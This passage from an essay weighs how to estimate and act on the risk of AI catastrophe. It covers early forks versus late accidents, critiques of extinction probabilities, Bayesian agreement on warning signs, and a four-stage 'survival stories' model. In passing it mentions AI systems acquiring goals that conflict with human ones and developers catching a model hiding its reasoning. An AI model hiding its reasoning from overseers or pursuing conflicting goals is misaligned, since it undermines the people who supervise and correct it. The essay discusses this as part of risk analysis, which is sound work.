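Even a correct figure for the chance of catastrophe would not show whether the outcome depends on an early fork or on late accidents. In one world, every history might carry a 10% risk because the result depends on late accidents that no early decision can influence. In another, an early fork might make catastrophe certain in one history in ten and leave the other nine safe. The average risk is 10% in both worlds. The first is like the wheel in the three toy histories, and the second is like the threshold.

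Drago describes a possible fork of this kind. He thinks companies have more reason to build AI that assists people while ordinary people still have money to spend. Once enough of them lose their jobs to automation, that market may shrink, and returning to the better path may become too expensive. Nobody knows whether he is right, but if he is, the point of no return would come well before the worst consequences.

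We can't tell which world we live in from multiples of arrival. Two companies would prove VP ≠ VNP on the same day about equally often in doomed histories and safe ones, so the proofs don't change the odds between the two worlds. They do show that the race is close, which may be dangerous. If it is, that would be a reason to raise the 10% in both worlds.

The difference matters because the value of trying to steer depends on timing. The table compares two efforts. The first comes before any fork and halves the chance of taking the bad branch. The second comes late and removes a fifth of the risk that still depends on chance events.

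| | Every history carries a 10% risk | An early fork dooms one history in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk without any effort | 10% | 10% |
| After the early effort | 10% | 5% |
| After the late effort | 8% | 10% |
| Risk for someone who can see which branch we took | 10% | 0% or 100% |

A less extreme fork would leave a 91% risk on the bad branch and a 1% risk on the good one. With one history in ten on the bad branch, the average risk is still 10%, since 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1. A late effort that removed a fifth of the risk on either branch would now lower the average to 8%, just as it would without a fork. If people could tell which branch they were on, they could make the effort only on the bad one, in one history out of ten, and still get 91% of the benefit.

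So people who think there was or will be a point where history could go different ways should value early influence and reliable warning signs. Those who think every possible history carries some of the risk should put more effort into late precautions, such as testing each new system before its release. Barnett and colleagues' advice to speed up AI development assumes that all paths lead to much the same outcome. That assumption is disputed, and the number of simultaneous inventions is not evidence for or against it.

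### Whether the numbers mean anything

The example of the two worlds assumes the 10% figure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has grounds for such a figure. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have a theory and a record of smaller impacts. Human extinction by AI has no comparable set of events and no accepted theory. Forecasters have only their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

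They illustrate the problem with a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

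A track record can't show which of them to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under two common ways of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts (with the logarithmic score) or about a trillion (with the Brier score) to tell with confidence which forecaster is better.

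That is a strong argument against trusting anyone to distinguish 1% from one in a million, but a much weaker one against trusting them to distinguish 1% from 30%. If someone gave 30% to each of a hundred comparable events and only one happened, the error would be obvious. Estimates in that range are hard to check because we lack comparable events, not because the probabilities are too small.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. This is consistent with their doubts about putting numbers on the risk, because people can know the direction of an effect without knowing the starting level. But people who think restrictions would reduce the risk can make the same point. The argument against numbers is therefore not a reason to prefer either side, although Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

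An event can be unprecedented and still have a well-founded probability. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit could predict the result if they saw a moon-sized rock coming towards it, because they would know how rocks move. AI is different because people disagree about the mechanism. Some expect capable systems to acquire goals that conflict with ours, and others expect companies and governments to notice faults and correct them. Both groups expected more capable models in 2026, so the year's progress is little evidence for one view over the other.

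This follows from Bayes' rule, under which a person's odds after seeing new evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is under one theory than under the other. If an optimist gives the dangerous theory a 1% chance and a pessimist gives it 50%, evidence that both theories predict equally well leaves them at 1% and 50%, however much of it they collect.

The optimist and the pessimist could make progress by agreeing beforehand on a warning sign that is more likely if the dangerous theory is true. If they agree that it is ten times as likely, seeing it once should raise the optimist's probability for the theory from 1% to about 9%, and the pessimist's from 50% to about 91%. A second, independent sign that is equally strong should raise them to about 50% and 99%. Without the agreement, each could interpret the same event as support for their own view. If developers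 catch a model hiding its reasoning, for example, the pessimist may see a dangerous tendency and the optimist may see supervision that works.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the more general objection that nothing could show a 30% chance of extinction to be mistaken, since both survival and extinction are compatible with it. By contrast, in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, others could have found the mistake by checking the records. The philosopher Alan Hájek's point about reference classes strengthens the objection. The probability we assign to extinction depends on whether we see AI as a new technology, a threat to a species or a change in the nature of intelligence, and there is no rule for choosing among them.

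This is right about an estimate of 30% but too sweeping as a general claim. Survival to the end of the century would favour an estimate of 5% over one of 95% by nineteen to one, but this evidence would come too late to be useful. The essay's recommendation to make specific claims that experiments can refute is sound, and it fits well with agreeing on warning signs. For example, researchers can predict whether a certain kind of training produces deceptive models, publish the prediction, and then test it.

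Others think that rough estimates are worth making anyway. "AI Survival Stories", a 2025 paper by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and co-authors, starts from four ways humanity could survive. AI may never become extremely powerful, because science hits a barrier or because people ban the research. If it does become powerful, its goals may not lead it to destroy us, or we may be able to detect and disable the systems that would. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so the paper estimates its chance from the chance that each one fails.

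If each story has a 50% chance of holding, given that those before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 60% chance, it is about 3%, and with 40% it is about 13%. Raising each estimate from 40% to 60% therefore cuts the chance that all four fail by a factor of about five. The estimates also can't be made separately, because the failures tend to go together. A world too divided to ban the research will probably also supervise it poorly.

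The probabilities are still guesses, but the method shows where people disagree, so two people whose estimates are 3% and 13% can find out whether they differ about science, politics or machines. The first three steps of Barnett and colleagues' argument bear mainly on the first two stories. If they are right that neither a scientific barrier nor a ban will hold, only the other two stories remain, and the risk in this example rises from 6% to 25%. Their argument about inevitability would then be a reason to worry more about alignment and supervision, and to want more time for both.

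Forecasts about AI also depend on what people are assumed to do. The chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth has a natural baseline, which is the chance if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because without human action there would be no AI. An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe depends on assumptions about how carefully companies will test their systems and what governments will require of them. Forecasters rarely state these assumptions. If they arrive at 10% by assuming that thousands of people will work hard to make AI safe, and those people relax because of the estimate, it will be too low.
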